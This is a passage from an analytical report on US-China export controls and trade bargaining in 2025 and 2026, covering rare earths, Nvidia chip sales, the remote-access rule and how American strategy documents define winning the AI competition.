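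Washington could hardly object to the principle of China's 50 percent rule, having issued its own ten days earlier. The ministry defended the rules as "an internationally common practice", according to a transcript published by the metals information service SMM. But the copying does not prove that the affiliates rule caused the whole package. China had created the legal power for Notice 61 in October 2024, and ten days is a short time to write six technical announcements. The ownership clause may have been added late to existing plans.

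### Why both governments backed down

On 10 October Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods and limits on software exports. Less than three weeks later he met Xi in Busan, South Korea, and they agreed to pause the escalation.

Each government could quickly do a lot of damage to the other, and neither could quickly replace what it would lose. American carmakers had already cut production earlier in the year because they lacked rare earths. *The Burn and the Choke* (Camba, 2026) reports that American defence stockpiles could sustain some manufacturers for several months, and that Hyundai and Kia held about a year's supply of rare earths and magnets. The new mines and refineries that could reduce China's advantage may not reach full capacity until the early 2030s, years after those stocks would run out.

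China was vulnerable too. Its chip designers depended on American software, and its AI companies still wanted American processors. Robin Brooks, an economist at the Brookings Institution, argued that tariffs were cutting so deeply into Chinese exporters' profits that Beijing had to escalate (Ma, 2025, *China's rare earth controls can 'forbid any country on Earth from participating'*). China's export restrictions also hurt its own manufacturers that use rare earths. Camba notes that the Chinese price of one important magnet material rose by about 40 percent in August 2025 after a disruption to shipments.

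Camba concludes that if both sides used their controls to the full, American chip controls would stay effective longer than China's rare earth controls, because other countries can learn to refine rare earths faster than China can catch up in advanced chips. That may be right about a long contest, but the White House had to think about car factories and missile production over the next year, when China's leverage was strongest. By the same reasoning, China had good cause to use that leverage in 2025, before alternative supplies were ready.

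The truce was also easier to reach because both governments were mostly pausing measures they had barely started. The affiliates rule had been in force for six weeks, with a temporary exemption for some transactions. The parts of Notice 61 about foreign-made goods were not due to start until 1 December. Pausing these measures meant giving up much less than reopening the older controls would have.

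This sequence fits poorly with the theory that restrictions and hostile strategy documents drive each other, and bargaining explains it well enough without the documents. In both cycles, one restriction provoked another within days or weeks, and the negotiators' own accounts are about tariffs, magnets and leverage. The White House let H20 sales resume in July, the same month it published its AI action plan.

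### What the truce suspended

| Measure | Length of the pause |
|---|---|
| American affiliates rule | 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, with automatic return the next day |
| American port fees on Chinese ships | One year from 10 November 2025 |
| China's six October announcements | 7 November 2025 to 10 November 2026 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | 9 November 2025 to 27 November 2026 |

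The dates come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), and the law firm Pillsbury. China has since extended its suspensions to January 2027.

The United States also cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by 10 percentage points and kept a larger increase on hold until 10 November 2026. According to the White House, China promised to buy at least 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year through 2028 and to drop its investigations of American chip companies.

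The truce left the older controls in place. The American list of concessions includes none of the chip and chipmaking rules of 2022 to 2024. China kept its April licensing requirement for seven rare earths and its ban on selling dual-use goods to the American military.

The two governments described the deal differently. The White House said China would issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, which would amount to "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". Pillsbury, which called the arrangement "a conditional pause, not a full rollback", found no mention of general licences in the Chinese ministry's announcements after the summit. A general licence would let approved buyers import without applying each time. Under the April rules, officials could still slow shipments by processing applications slowly, which American officials had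 complained about in May.

### Controls as bargaining chips

Bessent, not BIS, announced the suspension of the BIS rule, in a television interview on 30 October, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff (2025) pointed out with some astonishment. Critics of the deal thought this showed that the Treasury was trading away a national security rule in a tariff negotiation.

According to CSIS, the United States used to change an export control only when the danger changed, for instance because a rival behaved differently or the technology had become ordinary. It argues that if officials call a control essential and then exchange it for minerals, other governments have reason to doubt that it was ever about security. Allies may also hesitate to copy it, since their companies would lose sales and Washington might reverse course a few months later. Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025)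 made a similar complaint about the H20 in July, warning against blurring the line between security policy and trade policy.

The administration's own statements are the best evidence for this. In April, officials said the H20 needed a licence because it might go into a Chinese supercomputer. In August, when an interviewer asked whether the 15 percent deal put a price on national security, Bessent replied that the same chip raised no national security issue, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). BIS also changed its position on the affiliates rule. In September it wrote that the old standard was "not sufficient to adequately protect" American security, but in November it went back to that standard for a year.

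There is a reasonable case for bargaining with export controls. American law allows them for foreign policy purposes as well as military ones, and getting magnets for fighter jets is a security interest. China had already used its minerals as leverage, and an American government that refused to bargain with controls would have had to find another way to get the minerals or go without. The software and ethane restrictions lasted only weeks, and the United States got rare earth shipments moving again by lifting them. Lutnick's argument also gives a security reason for selling the H20, since Chinese companies that build on American chips have less reason to buy Huawei's.

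The reply is convincing for ethane, which nobody seriously thought was dangerous, but less so for the H20 and the affiliates rule, because BIS had justified both by specific risks that the bargain did nothing to reduce. A threat can also do damage that lasts after the government withdraws it. CSIS reports that China moved funding to its own chip-design software companies during the ban and kept its sense of urgency after the ban ended. The effect on allies is harder to establish. CSIS gives good reasons for them to be wary but no example of one that refused a control because of the 2025 deals.

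Bargaining with export controls also limited what BIS could do afterwards. Since the Busan meeting, according to CSIS, the United States has in effect paused every export control action that could seem aimed at China, because any of them might endanger the truce. That would include closing the loophole for subsidiaries. A month before the meeting, BIS had described this loophole as a way for listed companies to deceive their suppliers.

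## Why did the restrictions continue after the truce?

The truce suspended particular measures but left both governments free to adopt others. In 2026 the Pentagon, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and other American agencies kept restricting Chinese companies, using powers that the Busan deal did not cover. China responded with measures it had not promised to suspend. The United States had begun the year, however, by relaxing a control.

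### A looser export control meets a purchase ban

On 15 January, BIS opened a licence route for buyers inside China who wanted Nvidia's H200. The rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies that wanted the chips elsewhere. A Chinese internet company could therefore apply to buy H200s for a data centre in Shanghai, but had almost no chance of getting them for one it owned in Malaysia. It could still rent time on chips that a Malaysian company owned, because renting needed no licence.

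BIS allowed the route only for chips already on sale in the United States, and required applicants to list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. It expected about 100 more licence applications a year. It said the change was needed to maintain American "technological superiority", which is also the usual argument for the controls.

Chinese buyers also faced a restriction from their own government, which had decided to keep foreign AI chips out of state-funded data centres. The ban came before the January rule, so it was not a response to that rule. It fits the policy of self-reliance better, because it guarantees customers for Huawei and its domestic rivals. The ban did not cover private companies building with their own money, and Tencent and Alibaba were among those that received American approval to buy.

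Nvidia had stopped these sales by late November. Chinese companies that had planned to run existing AI models on the H200 would have to revise their plans, an industry analyst said in Tao (2026), *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, said sales of the next generation of chips would face stricter procedures. He also said the administration would tighten controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China.

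### June: a military list and two rare earth companies

For some months after the truce, the United States mostly held back on new restrictions. Reuters' *As Trump reins in China tech curbs* (2026) counted 131 Chinese additions to the Entity List in 2025, about half as many as in 2024. In February 2026 the Pentagon published a list that newly included Alibaba and Baidu, then withdrew it, saying it might need changes.

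China, meanwhile, was building up its own export control system. Reuters found that it had introduced or expanded controls 29 times since October 2020, compared with six times in the five years before. It was also hiring people who could run its most ambitious rules, even though those rules were on hold. The Commerce Ministry advertised 45 posts that could involve export control work, up from 11 in both 2022 and 2023.

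In May the United States moved to close a loophole covering the overseas units of Chinese firms, according to Stanciuc's *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (2026). China responded only verbally. On 4 June a ministry spokeswoman urged Washington to correct its "erroneous practices", Global Times reported in *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026).

A few days later the Pentagon published a longer list of companies it links to the Chinese military, including leading technology firms. This time China went beyond protest and, on 22 June, put ten American firms on its export control list and barred 46 from government procurement, according to Seth's *US-China rare earth clash 2.0*. The export control listing prohibits anyone in any country from transferring Chinese dual-use goods to those ten firms.

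The ministry called this a response to "malicious actions" by the US government. In 2023 it had denied that its gallium licences targeted anyone, but now it openly announced countermeasures.

Two of the ten firms were MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), in *China Targets the U.S. Rare Earth Comeback* (2026), describes them as the largest recipients of federal investment in rare earth independence, with $550 million and $1.6 billion respectively. Neither had much to do with the Chinese companies on the Pentagon's list, although the Pentagon is a major investor in MP Materials. But they are supposed to end America's dependence on Chinese rare earths, and China has good reason to slow them down because it loses leverage as alternatives appear.

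The immediate damage was small because both firms had already moved away from direct Chinese supplies, and neither reported disruption. FDD expects the harm to come from uncertainty, because a processor in Australia or Malaysia that uses Chinese inputs must now consider whether it could lose them by selling to MP Materials. Enforcing the ban abroad would also hurt China, since it would push such countries to choose between China and the United States.

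China retaliated against ten companies, but it kept the October 2025 rules and the ban on gallium sales to the United States suspended. Those measures could stop whole industries, so FDD went too far in concluding that the pause in "minerals warfare" was over.

### August: drones, laboratories and printers

China's next package of countermeasures had little to do with AI. The Commerce Ministry announced it on 5 August and said it was responding to restrictions that the United States, mostly through the FCC, had imposed since Busan on Chinese telecommunications operators, testing laboratories, drones, routers and submarine cables. The ministry also cited new import curbs on robots and power inverters, according to China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026).

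The United States had also added more than 40 Chinese companies to a list under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which blocks imports linked to forced labour in Xinjiang. It did so a day after the two countries' chief trade negotiators met.

China's answer had several parts:

- Exports of drones, their key components and related technology to the United States now need case-by-case review, with no access to simplified licensing.
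- Chinese organisations may not deal with seven named American companies and organisations. China sanctioned six for helping with the Xinjiang restrictions, and the seventh, an Arizona laboratory called Compliance Testing, for assisting the FCC.
- American certification bodies may no longer carry out follow-up factory inspections for China's compulsory product certificate.
- The authorities opened a national security investigation into imported printers and copiers that contain foreign software, the first such investigation in foreign trade.

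The investigation may matter most. The consultancy Eurasia Group noted that China could extend the mechanism to other sectors, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing launches its broadest trade retaliation since Busan truce* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. Eurasia Group also thought the sanctions over Xinjiang could have "significant implications", because American firms in China may now face Chinese penalties for helping to enforce American law.

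The ministry called the package "overall restrained", which is fair, since it left out rare earths and the ministry could reverse most of it quickly. Xi was due in Washington the following month, and Peter Alexander of the advisory firm Z-Ben thought both sides were collecting restrictions they could "horse trade" at the summit. If he was right, an upcoming summit can lead governments to add new restrictions as well as remove old ones.

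Eurasia Group also said the United States would put the truce at risk if it restricted Chinese open-weight models or cut Chinese firms' access to chips through cloud services. The United States cut that access three months later.

### The remote-access rule of 16 November

BIS's definition of an export allowed Chinese companies to rent chips that they could not legally buy. In 2009 the agency issued an opinion that providing computing power over a network was not an export, since nothing left the country, and it confirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley recounts the history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer could hire Nvidia's best chips by the hour in Malaysia or Thailand and use the results at home.

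Rented overseas data centres had become a large part of China's supply of advanced compute. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that they would provide nearly a third of that supply by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 percent, according to the Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). The House of Representatives had passed a bill against remote access in January, the same month BIS opened the H200 route.

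BIS issued its own rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. One part of it requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion to China. Shipments to companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt, on condition of monthly reports. Amazon could therefore still equip a data centre in Singapore without a licence, while a Singaporean competitor would need one.

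Another part, which applies worldwide, requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with a headquarters or parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure used in the H200 rule. An H200 scores a little under 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Training a large model takes thousands of chips.

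The details rule out the obvious ways to avoid the threshold. Chips split between two buildings still count together if the operator links them to work as one system. Putting American chips into a foreign-made server does not exempt them under the de minimis rule. The control still applies after the sale. If an operator bought the chips for German customers and later rents them to a Chinese one, the change of use can itself require a licence.

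Operators that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". A Malaysian company that rents 1,000 H200s to a Chinese AI developer, for example, is over the threshold and must get a licence by February to continue. Because it is in Malaysia, it also needs a licence to import more advanced chips, whoever will use them. Cutting the Chinese contract to fewer than 750 chips would remove the first requirement but not the second.

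BIS exempted recommendation systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose the products and videos people see. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, says the department exempted these systems because they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption will be hard to police, since the same GPU can both rank videos and train a language model.

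The rule also requires foundries and packaging firms to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless they can show otherwise, and it gives them fewer ways to do so when BIS has not approved the chip's designer. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or new licence requirements, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

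The rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights. BIS had promised in May 2025 to rescind and replace the Diffusion Rule but did neither for 18 months, while billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used, as AsiaOne reports. The Diffusion Rule would have capped chip exports to all five countries that now need licences. The Trump administration dropped the worldwide system because it burdened friendly countries, then brought back part of it for the countries where Chinese firms had gone to rent computing power.

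The new rule's effect depends on enforcement, and its legal basis is not entirely settled. The law firm Morrison Foerster finds that BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centres that were already serving Chinese companies. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027, and the firm expects the main subjects to include the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites.

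### Who wanted the rule

BIS (2026) revealed a quarrel in its announcement by describing the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

A few days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had made another disagreement public, saying that four agencies had wanted to blacklist the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed but that the Commerce Department had not. American officials suspect Megaspeed of passing Nvidia chips to China. The company says it complies with all applicable laws. Asked about the dispute, President Trump said that one side wanted "to be friendly with China" and the other "a blowup with China", and that both views were acceptable.

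In 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the suspension of Commerce's affiliates rule. A year later, the Treasury was writing a tougher rule than Commerce had been willing to issue. This reversal of roles makes it hard to explain American policy by sorting the departments into hawks and doves. The Treasury may have come to see the rented chips as a real danger, or as a useful bargaining point before a summit.

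The timing fits the second reading. The rule appeared three days before Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen, and AsiaOne notes that Trump had threatened or imposed technology restrictions before earlier meetings. But the administration also had domestic reasons to act that week. The Republicans had just lost the midterm elections, which strengthened calls for a harder line on China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned over an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Huang had been the most prominent advocate of selling chips to China, and Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, said the affair had cast doubt on the whole argument for sales.

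The scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content. Wiley called the rule "long-awaited", the House had passed a bill on the same subject ten months before, and the provisions were too detailed to have been drafted in a week. No new Chinese restriction prompted the rule. As in 2023, the United States was mainly closing a gap in its own earlier controls. This gap had grown because Chinese companies could not buy the chips directly.

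### Why China held back

China's first response was angry. On 17 November the foreign ministry accused the United States of economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) from Xinhua, the state news agency. The Commerce Ministry was more careful, asking for talks and threatening countermeasures only if the United States were to "insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

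A week later, the ministry could have retaliated by letting its suspension of the December 2024 mineral ban expire on 27 November. Instead, on 24 November, it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). At about the same time, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets.

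Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry's academy, attributed the decision to patience. He told The Straits Times that American agencies had "different practices" and that China was waiting while the United States decided what it wanted. To Global Times he described the extension as "goodwill and flexibility". Zhou has an interest in presenting the decision this way, but his point about American agencies is reasonable. The department that issued the rule had publicly denied writing it, and Trump was lobbying for Huang to return to Nvidia, which he soon did. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, called that return "a huge victory" for China because it showed that Trump still believed in selling technology there.

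Other observers thought China was holding its leverage in reserve. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University argued that Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce while retaining "a re-escalation switch" in case the next American move went further. The length of the extension supports this view, since it lasts only two months and the first suspension lasted a year.

Another possible explanation for the two months is that the ministry was simply aligning its deadlines. Analysts quoted in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) noted that the new date roughly matches the rest of the truce, and the tariff relief and the pause on China's October rare earth rules both run out on 10 January. Wilder also thinks China had probably planned the extension before Huang came back, although announcing it some days early may have been a message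 to Trump.

Xi's domestic politics are a third possible reason. The Communist Party holds a leadership congress in 2027, at which Xi is likely to win a fourth term, and a purge of senior officials is continuing. A stable relationship with the United States would leave Xi freer to deal with both. But the congress was also approaching in June and August, when China did retaliate. Domestic politics can explain a general preference for calm, but not why China punished ten companies over a Pentagon list and no one over a rule that threatened up to a third of its future advanced compute.

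The rule's status in late November better explains that difference. The Pentagon's list was final when China responded to it, while the remote-access rule was still open for comment and existing data centres had until February to comply. China could wait to see how many licences the United States granted, and Xi would meet Trump again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Florida. If China had retaliated at once, it could no longer have used the threat of retaliation to influence the rule, the licensing decisions or the summit. On this view, being patient and holding leverage in reserve are much the same strategy, which can be judged only after the January and February deadlines.

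In August, Eurasia Group warned that restricting cloud access would endanger the truce. That warning had therefore not come true by the end of November. When Tao reviewed the dispute on 30 November, the ministry's statement of 17 November was still the only official Chinese response to mention.

### What Congress may add

Congress could upset this calculation. In July, lawmakers moved three export control bills into the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The three are the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act on chipmaking tools, and the Chip Security Act, which is aimed at smuggling. China denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

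The bills gained support after the Nvidia scandal. On 3 December Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee, where both parties treated the matter as a failure of export controls. The Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that "our national security was jeopardized" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, asked why the government had let Nvidia put profits first. That day Scott signalled support for the chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*).

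Scott's approval was the last one the sponsors needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Nvidia's Blackwell chips are one generation ahead of the H200. On 8 December a senior House Republican released the defence bill, which is more than 4,000 pages long and includes three chip measures. The House could vote on it that week, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026).

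The two governments have been trading controls since 2025, but a ban in a statute would be harder to trade away. The administration could suspend the affiliates rule in Busan because BIS had written the rule and could pause it. If Congress bans Blackwell sales, Trump can offer them to Xi only as far as the law allows. Supporters of the bill want that limit after the bargaining over the H20. The ban would also leave American negotiators with less to offer in January, when the tariff relief and the suspensions of China's mineral controls expire.

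## How do American strategy documents describe AI competition with China?

The members of Congress who want to ban Blackwell sales and the officials who license H200s both argue that they are protecting America's lead in AI. Both can argue this because American strategy documents have used two measures of winning. The older measure is how far the United States is ahead of China. Since 2025 the White House has also measured winning by how much of the world runs on American technology.

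These texts differ in authority. A commission can only advise, a speech announces a direction, and an action plan mostly lists recommendations, but a presidential memorandum gives agencies orders with deadlines.

### Two generations ahead

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice-chair. The 15 members included the heads of Oracle and of Amazon's cloud business. Both businesses sell computing to the government, so they could benefit from the hundreds of billions of dollars in federal spending that the commission asked for.

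NSCAI's *Final Report*, published in March 2021, describes a contest over economic and military power as a whole. The commissioners thought American technological predominance was under threat for the first time since the Second World War, and that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to become the world's leader in AI within a decade. They wrote that the race for AI supremacy was "not like the space race to the moon", because AI is an entire field rather than a single breakthrough.

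The commission defined winning as having armed forces and intelligence agencies ready to use AI widely by 2025 and keeping the United States "at least two generations ahead of China" in advanced chips. A generation is one step in chip manufacturing, such as the move from 7 to 5 nanometres.

Schmidt and Work, in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, described China as "an AI peer in many areas" and its domestic surveillance as a "chilling precedent". NSCAI's *Chapter 9* lists Chinese successes in language processing, facial recognition and academic research. The commissioners wrote that none of these would be a security concern if China did not have a "single-party authoritarian regime" hostile to American interests.

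NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* proposed narrower export controls than the ones that followed in October 2022. It asked the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to adopt a joint presumption of denial on export licences to China for two kinds of lithography machine: extreme ultraviolet machines, which make the finest patterns, and an older kind that could still make chips at 16 nanometres and below. China was vulnerable to these controls because it accounted for 29 percent of the world's imports of chipmaking equipment from 2014 to 2018 and had none of the largest or most advanced toolmakers.

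The commission wanted much milder controls on the best AI chips. American sellers would certify that the chips would not be used for mass surveillance, and would report their sales to China. The commission expected controls on algorithms to fail because algorithms were already widely available. It also warned that "sweeping controls on general-use semiconductors" would substantially damage the American chip industry.

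*Chapter 14* of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) report recommends using export controls to keep sensitive equipment from competitors and "to slow competitors' efforts to develop indigenous industries" with defence uses. An official American report therefore proposed holding back Chinese industry 19 months before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried it on a large scale.

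Other passages describe a relationship that is not zero-sum. The commissioners called the ties between American and Chinese researchers and companies "often mutually beneficial" and thought that cutting them abruptly could harm Americans. They preferred "targeted disentanglement" in a few critical sectors. They noted that 85 to 90 percent of the top Chinese doctoral students in the United States stayed after graduating, which is a reason to keep admitting them.

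The commission also proposed a regular high-level dialogue with China, partly to find joint projects in areas such as climate change and disaster relief. It asked Washington to affirm that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China.

### "As large of a lead as possible"

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, dropped the two-generation target on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the October controls. He was speaking to the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt had founded to continue the commission's work. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, said the United States had followed a "sliding scale" under which it needed to stay "only a couple of generations ahead". He said the country now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies,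 such as advanced logic and memory chips.

With the largest possible lead as the aim, there is always a case for another restriction, whereas a government seeking a two-generation lead can stop tightening its controls once it reaches one. The new aim also made delaying China by a year as valuable as moving the United States forward by a year, since both widen the lead equally.

The sanctions on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine encouraged Sullivan. He said they had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment, and concluded that export controls could be "a new strategic asset". In his view, they could harm adversaries and even weaken their forces over time, as well as deny them sensitive goods. Russia is an odd model for China, though, because it had little chip industry of its own, while China had a large one and a government prepared to pay for its growth.

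He named China only twice, in remarks on science education and on companies that take American chip subsidies, but he clearly also meant China when he described "a competitor that is determined to overtake U.S. technological leadership" and would spend almost without limit to do it. He announced no specific chip controls but promised to keep working on limits on American investment in sensitive technologies abroad.

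Sullivan's speech had four themes, and controls were only part of one. He spent more time on research, immigration and allies. He was especially proud of the CHIPS Act, and compared its $52 billion for American chip manufacturing and research to the Manhattan Project. The United States can gain from a new factory in Arizona or a talented immigrant engineer without China losing anything. Sullivan also listed clean energy among the three most important families of technology, and gave the health of the planet as one reason.

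### Norms, and a Manhattan Project

In October 2024, Biden added a second test of success with the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which mainly set out how security agencies should adopt and protect AI. CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* gives the memorandum's length as nearly 40 pages.

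Biden warned that the government risked "losing ground to strategic competitors" if it moved too slowly. He did not name China when setting out his policy and objectives, referring instead to "strategic competitors" or "foreign states". He said success would depend on "the preeminence of United States technology and innovation", but also on American leadership in developing global norms and in institutions based on international law and human rights.

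This memorandum is the hardest of the presidential documents to read as zero-sum under the second test. A norm against using AI to design pathogens, for example, would protect people in China as much as Americans. Biden also wanted international rules that promote "worldwide benefits from AI", and had the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute offer developers voluntary tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. But he planned to build this framework with "allies and partners". He also argued that giving up America's technological edge would weaken safety and democratic norms everywhere, which implied that the United States had to stay ahead to write the rules.

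The memorandum's protective measures were mostly about people and secrets. Biden ordered agencies to:

- speed up visas for foreign AI specialists
- identify the points in the AI supply chain that foreign actors could most plausibly disrupt
- make foreign theft of AI research a higher priority for intelligence agencies
- consider, when screening foreign investments, whether a buyer would learn how an American company trains its models.

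The administration left chip controls to BIS, which issued the AI Diffusion Rule less than three months later.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up in 2000 to advise it on the consequences of trade with China, made a much more dramatic proposal in November 2024. Its annual report recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system at least as good as humans at all intellectual work. The government would sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give their equipment orders the highest national priority.

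This was advice to Congress, not government policy. Unlike the government's own documents, it treats AI competition as a race that the first country to build AGI would win. Neither Sullivan nor Biden had described success that way, and President Trump has not adopted the programme in any of his AI strategy documents.

### American technology everywhere

The Trump administration revived the comparison to the space race, which the 2021 commission had rejected. The introduction to the White House's 2025 plan, *America's AI Action Plan*, says that the United States and its allies must win the AI race "just like we won the space race". It was written by Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, David Sacks, his adviser on AI, and Marco Rubio, who was then both secretary of state and national security adviser. The plan has "Winning the Race" on its cover and describes a race "to achieve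 global dominance".

America's AI Action Plan gave a new explanation of what the winner gets: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain economic and military benefits. An ecosystem here includes chips, data centres, models, applications and everyone who builds on them. A country that runs its hospitals and ministries on American systems will train its engineers to use them and probably buy the next version. If enough countries do this, other suppliers will have to follow American standards.

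The administration therefore wanted to export the "full AI technology stack", from hardware to standards, to every country willing to join an American alliance. It considered turning these countries away "an unforced error", because they would buy from America's rivals instead. The Commerce Department would collect proposals for complete packages from groups of companies, and agencies such as the Export-Import Bank would help close the deals. Officials supported open-weight models for a similar reason. Anyone can build on these models, so some could become global standards, which gives them "geostrategic value".

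This differed sharply from Biden's Diffusion Rule, which would have rationed chips to most of the world. It was closer to the position of the 2021 commission, which had also wanted allies to coordinate investment in the worldwide adoption of digital technology and to defend technical standards. The commission saw such exports as supporting its main goal of a technological lead, but in 2025 they became part of the definition of winning.

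The plan mostly refers to "adversaries" and "rivals", and names China in a few places. In one, it objects that Chinese companies have tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. In another, it directs government evaluators to test Chinese models for agreement with "Chinese Communist Party talking points".

On controls, the three officials asked for more than Biden had imposed:

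- Advanced AI chips might carry features that verify their location, so that officials could tell whether any had reached a country of concern.
- The Commerce Department and intelligence agencies would watch for countries where traders were diverting chips.
- New export controls would cover parts of chipmaking machines, since existing rules covered mainly the complete systems.
- The United States would press allies to copy its controls and not to "backfill", or take over the sales American companies gave up. If allies refused, Washington could use the foreign direct product rule or tariffs against them.

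America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, describes advanced computing power as essential to both economic growth and new military capabilities, and therefore treats denying it to "foreign adversaries" as a matter of national security. The plan promotes exports to allies and partners, so its case for exports does not support the White House's decision the same month to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again.

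The National Security Strategy of November 2025 gave AI much less space. The White House said it wanted American technology and standards, particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, to "drive the world forward". It described China mainly as an economic competitor whose subsidies, intellectual property theft and hold on supply chains had hurt the United States. It also expected that keeping America's economic and technological superiority would deter a war in Asia.

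The strategy's guidance on restrictions was general: trade with China should be balanced and avoid sensitive goods. But the White House also hoped for a "genuinely mutually advantageous economic relationship with Beijing", language about as far from zero-sum as in any American document of these years. Two months later BIS opened the licence route for the H200, a chip that would have counted as sensitive under most of the 2022 reasoning.

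The United States continued to promote AI exports at an AI summit in India in February 2026. Kratsios led an American delegation that offered allies "cutting-edge and sovereign AI technologies", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Sovereignty here means that a country controls the AI it runs, though on American equipment. Kratsios also spoke of "the rejection of global governance", whereas Biden had counted leadership in global norms as part of success sixteen months earlier.

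The delegation included Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state. In 2024 he had served on the commission that called for the AGI programme and had publicly defended the idea.

### The military advantage returns

In June 2026, Trump returned to the older measure of winning in orders to the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced Biden's 2024 memorandum and promised a "decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries" and "technical overmatch", a military term for being clearly stronger than an opponent.

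Trump wrote in this memorandum that "our competitors" had gone on developing AI and autonomous technology for military and intelligence use "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties", but he did not name China. He directed intelligence agencies to prioritize studying foreign AI technology and policy that threatens American security or competitiveness, and the State Department to plan how to share the findings with allies.

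The memorandum contains no export controls. Its closest equivalent is to help AI companies protect their systems from "malicious distillation attacks", in which a competitor trains a model on a better model's answers. A ban on shipping chips would not stop these attacks, because a competitor can carry them out over an ordinary internet connection.

Trump was at least as concerned about American suppliers. He blamed earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and ordered agencies to ensure no company could disable or alter an AI system that American forces relied on. With limited exceptions, agencies had to end contracts with companies that repeatedly acted against the policy. They had 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they could get new models from several suppliers quickly. Like the 2021 commission, Trump saw the federal government's slow adoption of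 AI as one of the main obstacles to staying ahead.

The White House published two further texts on 29 September 2026. The *Fact Sheet* (2026) explains that Trump's executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence". Federal agencies now write "Super Intelligence", although the law firm Arnold & Porter noted in November 2026 that the legal definition had not changed. The new term covers spam filters as well as the most powerful models, so its use in a government text does not mean that officials are discussing machines more capable than people.

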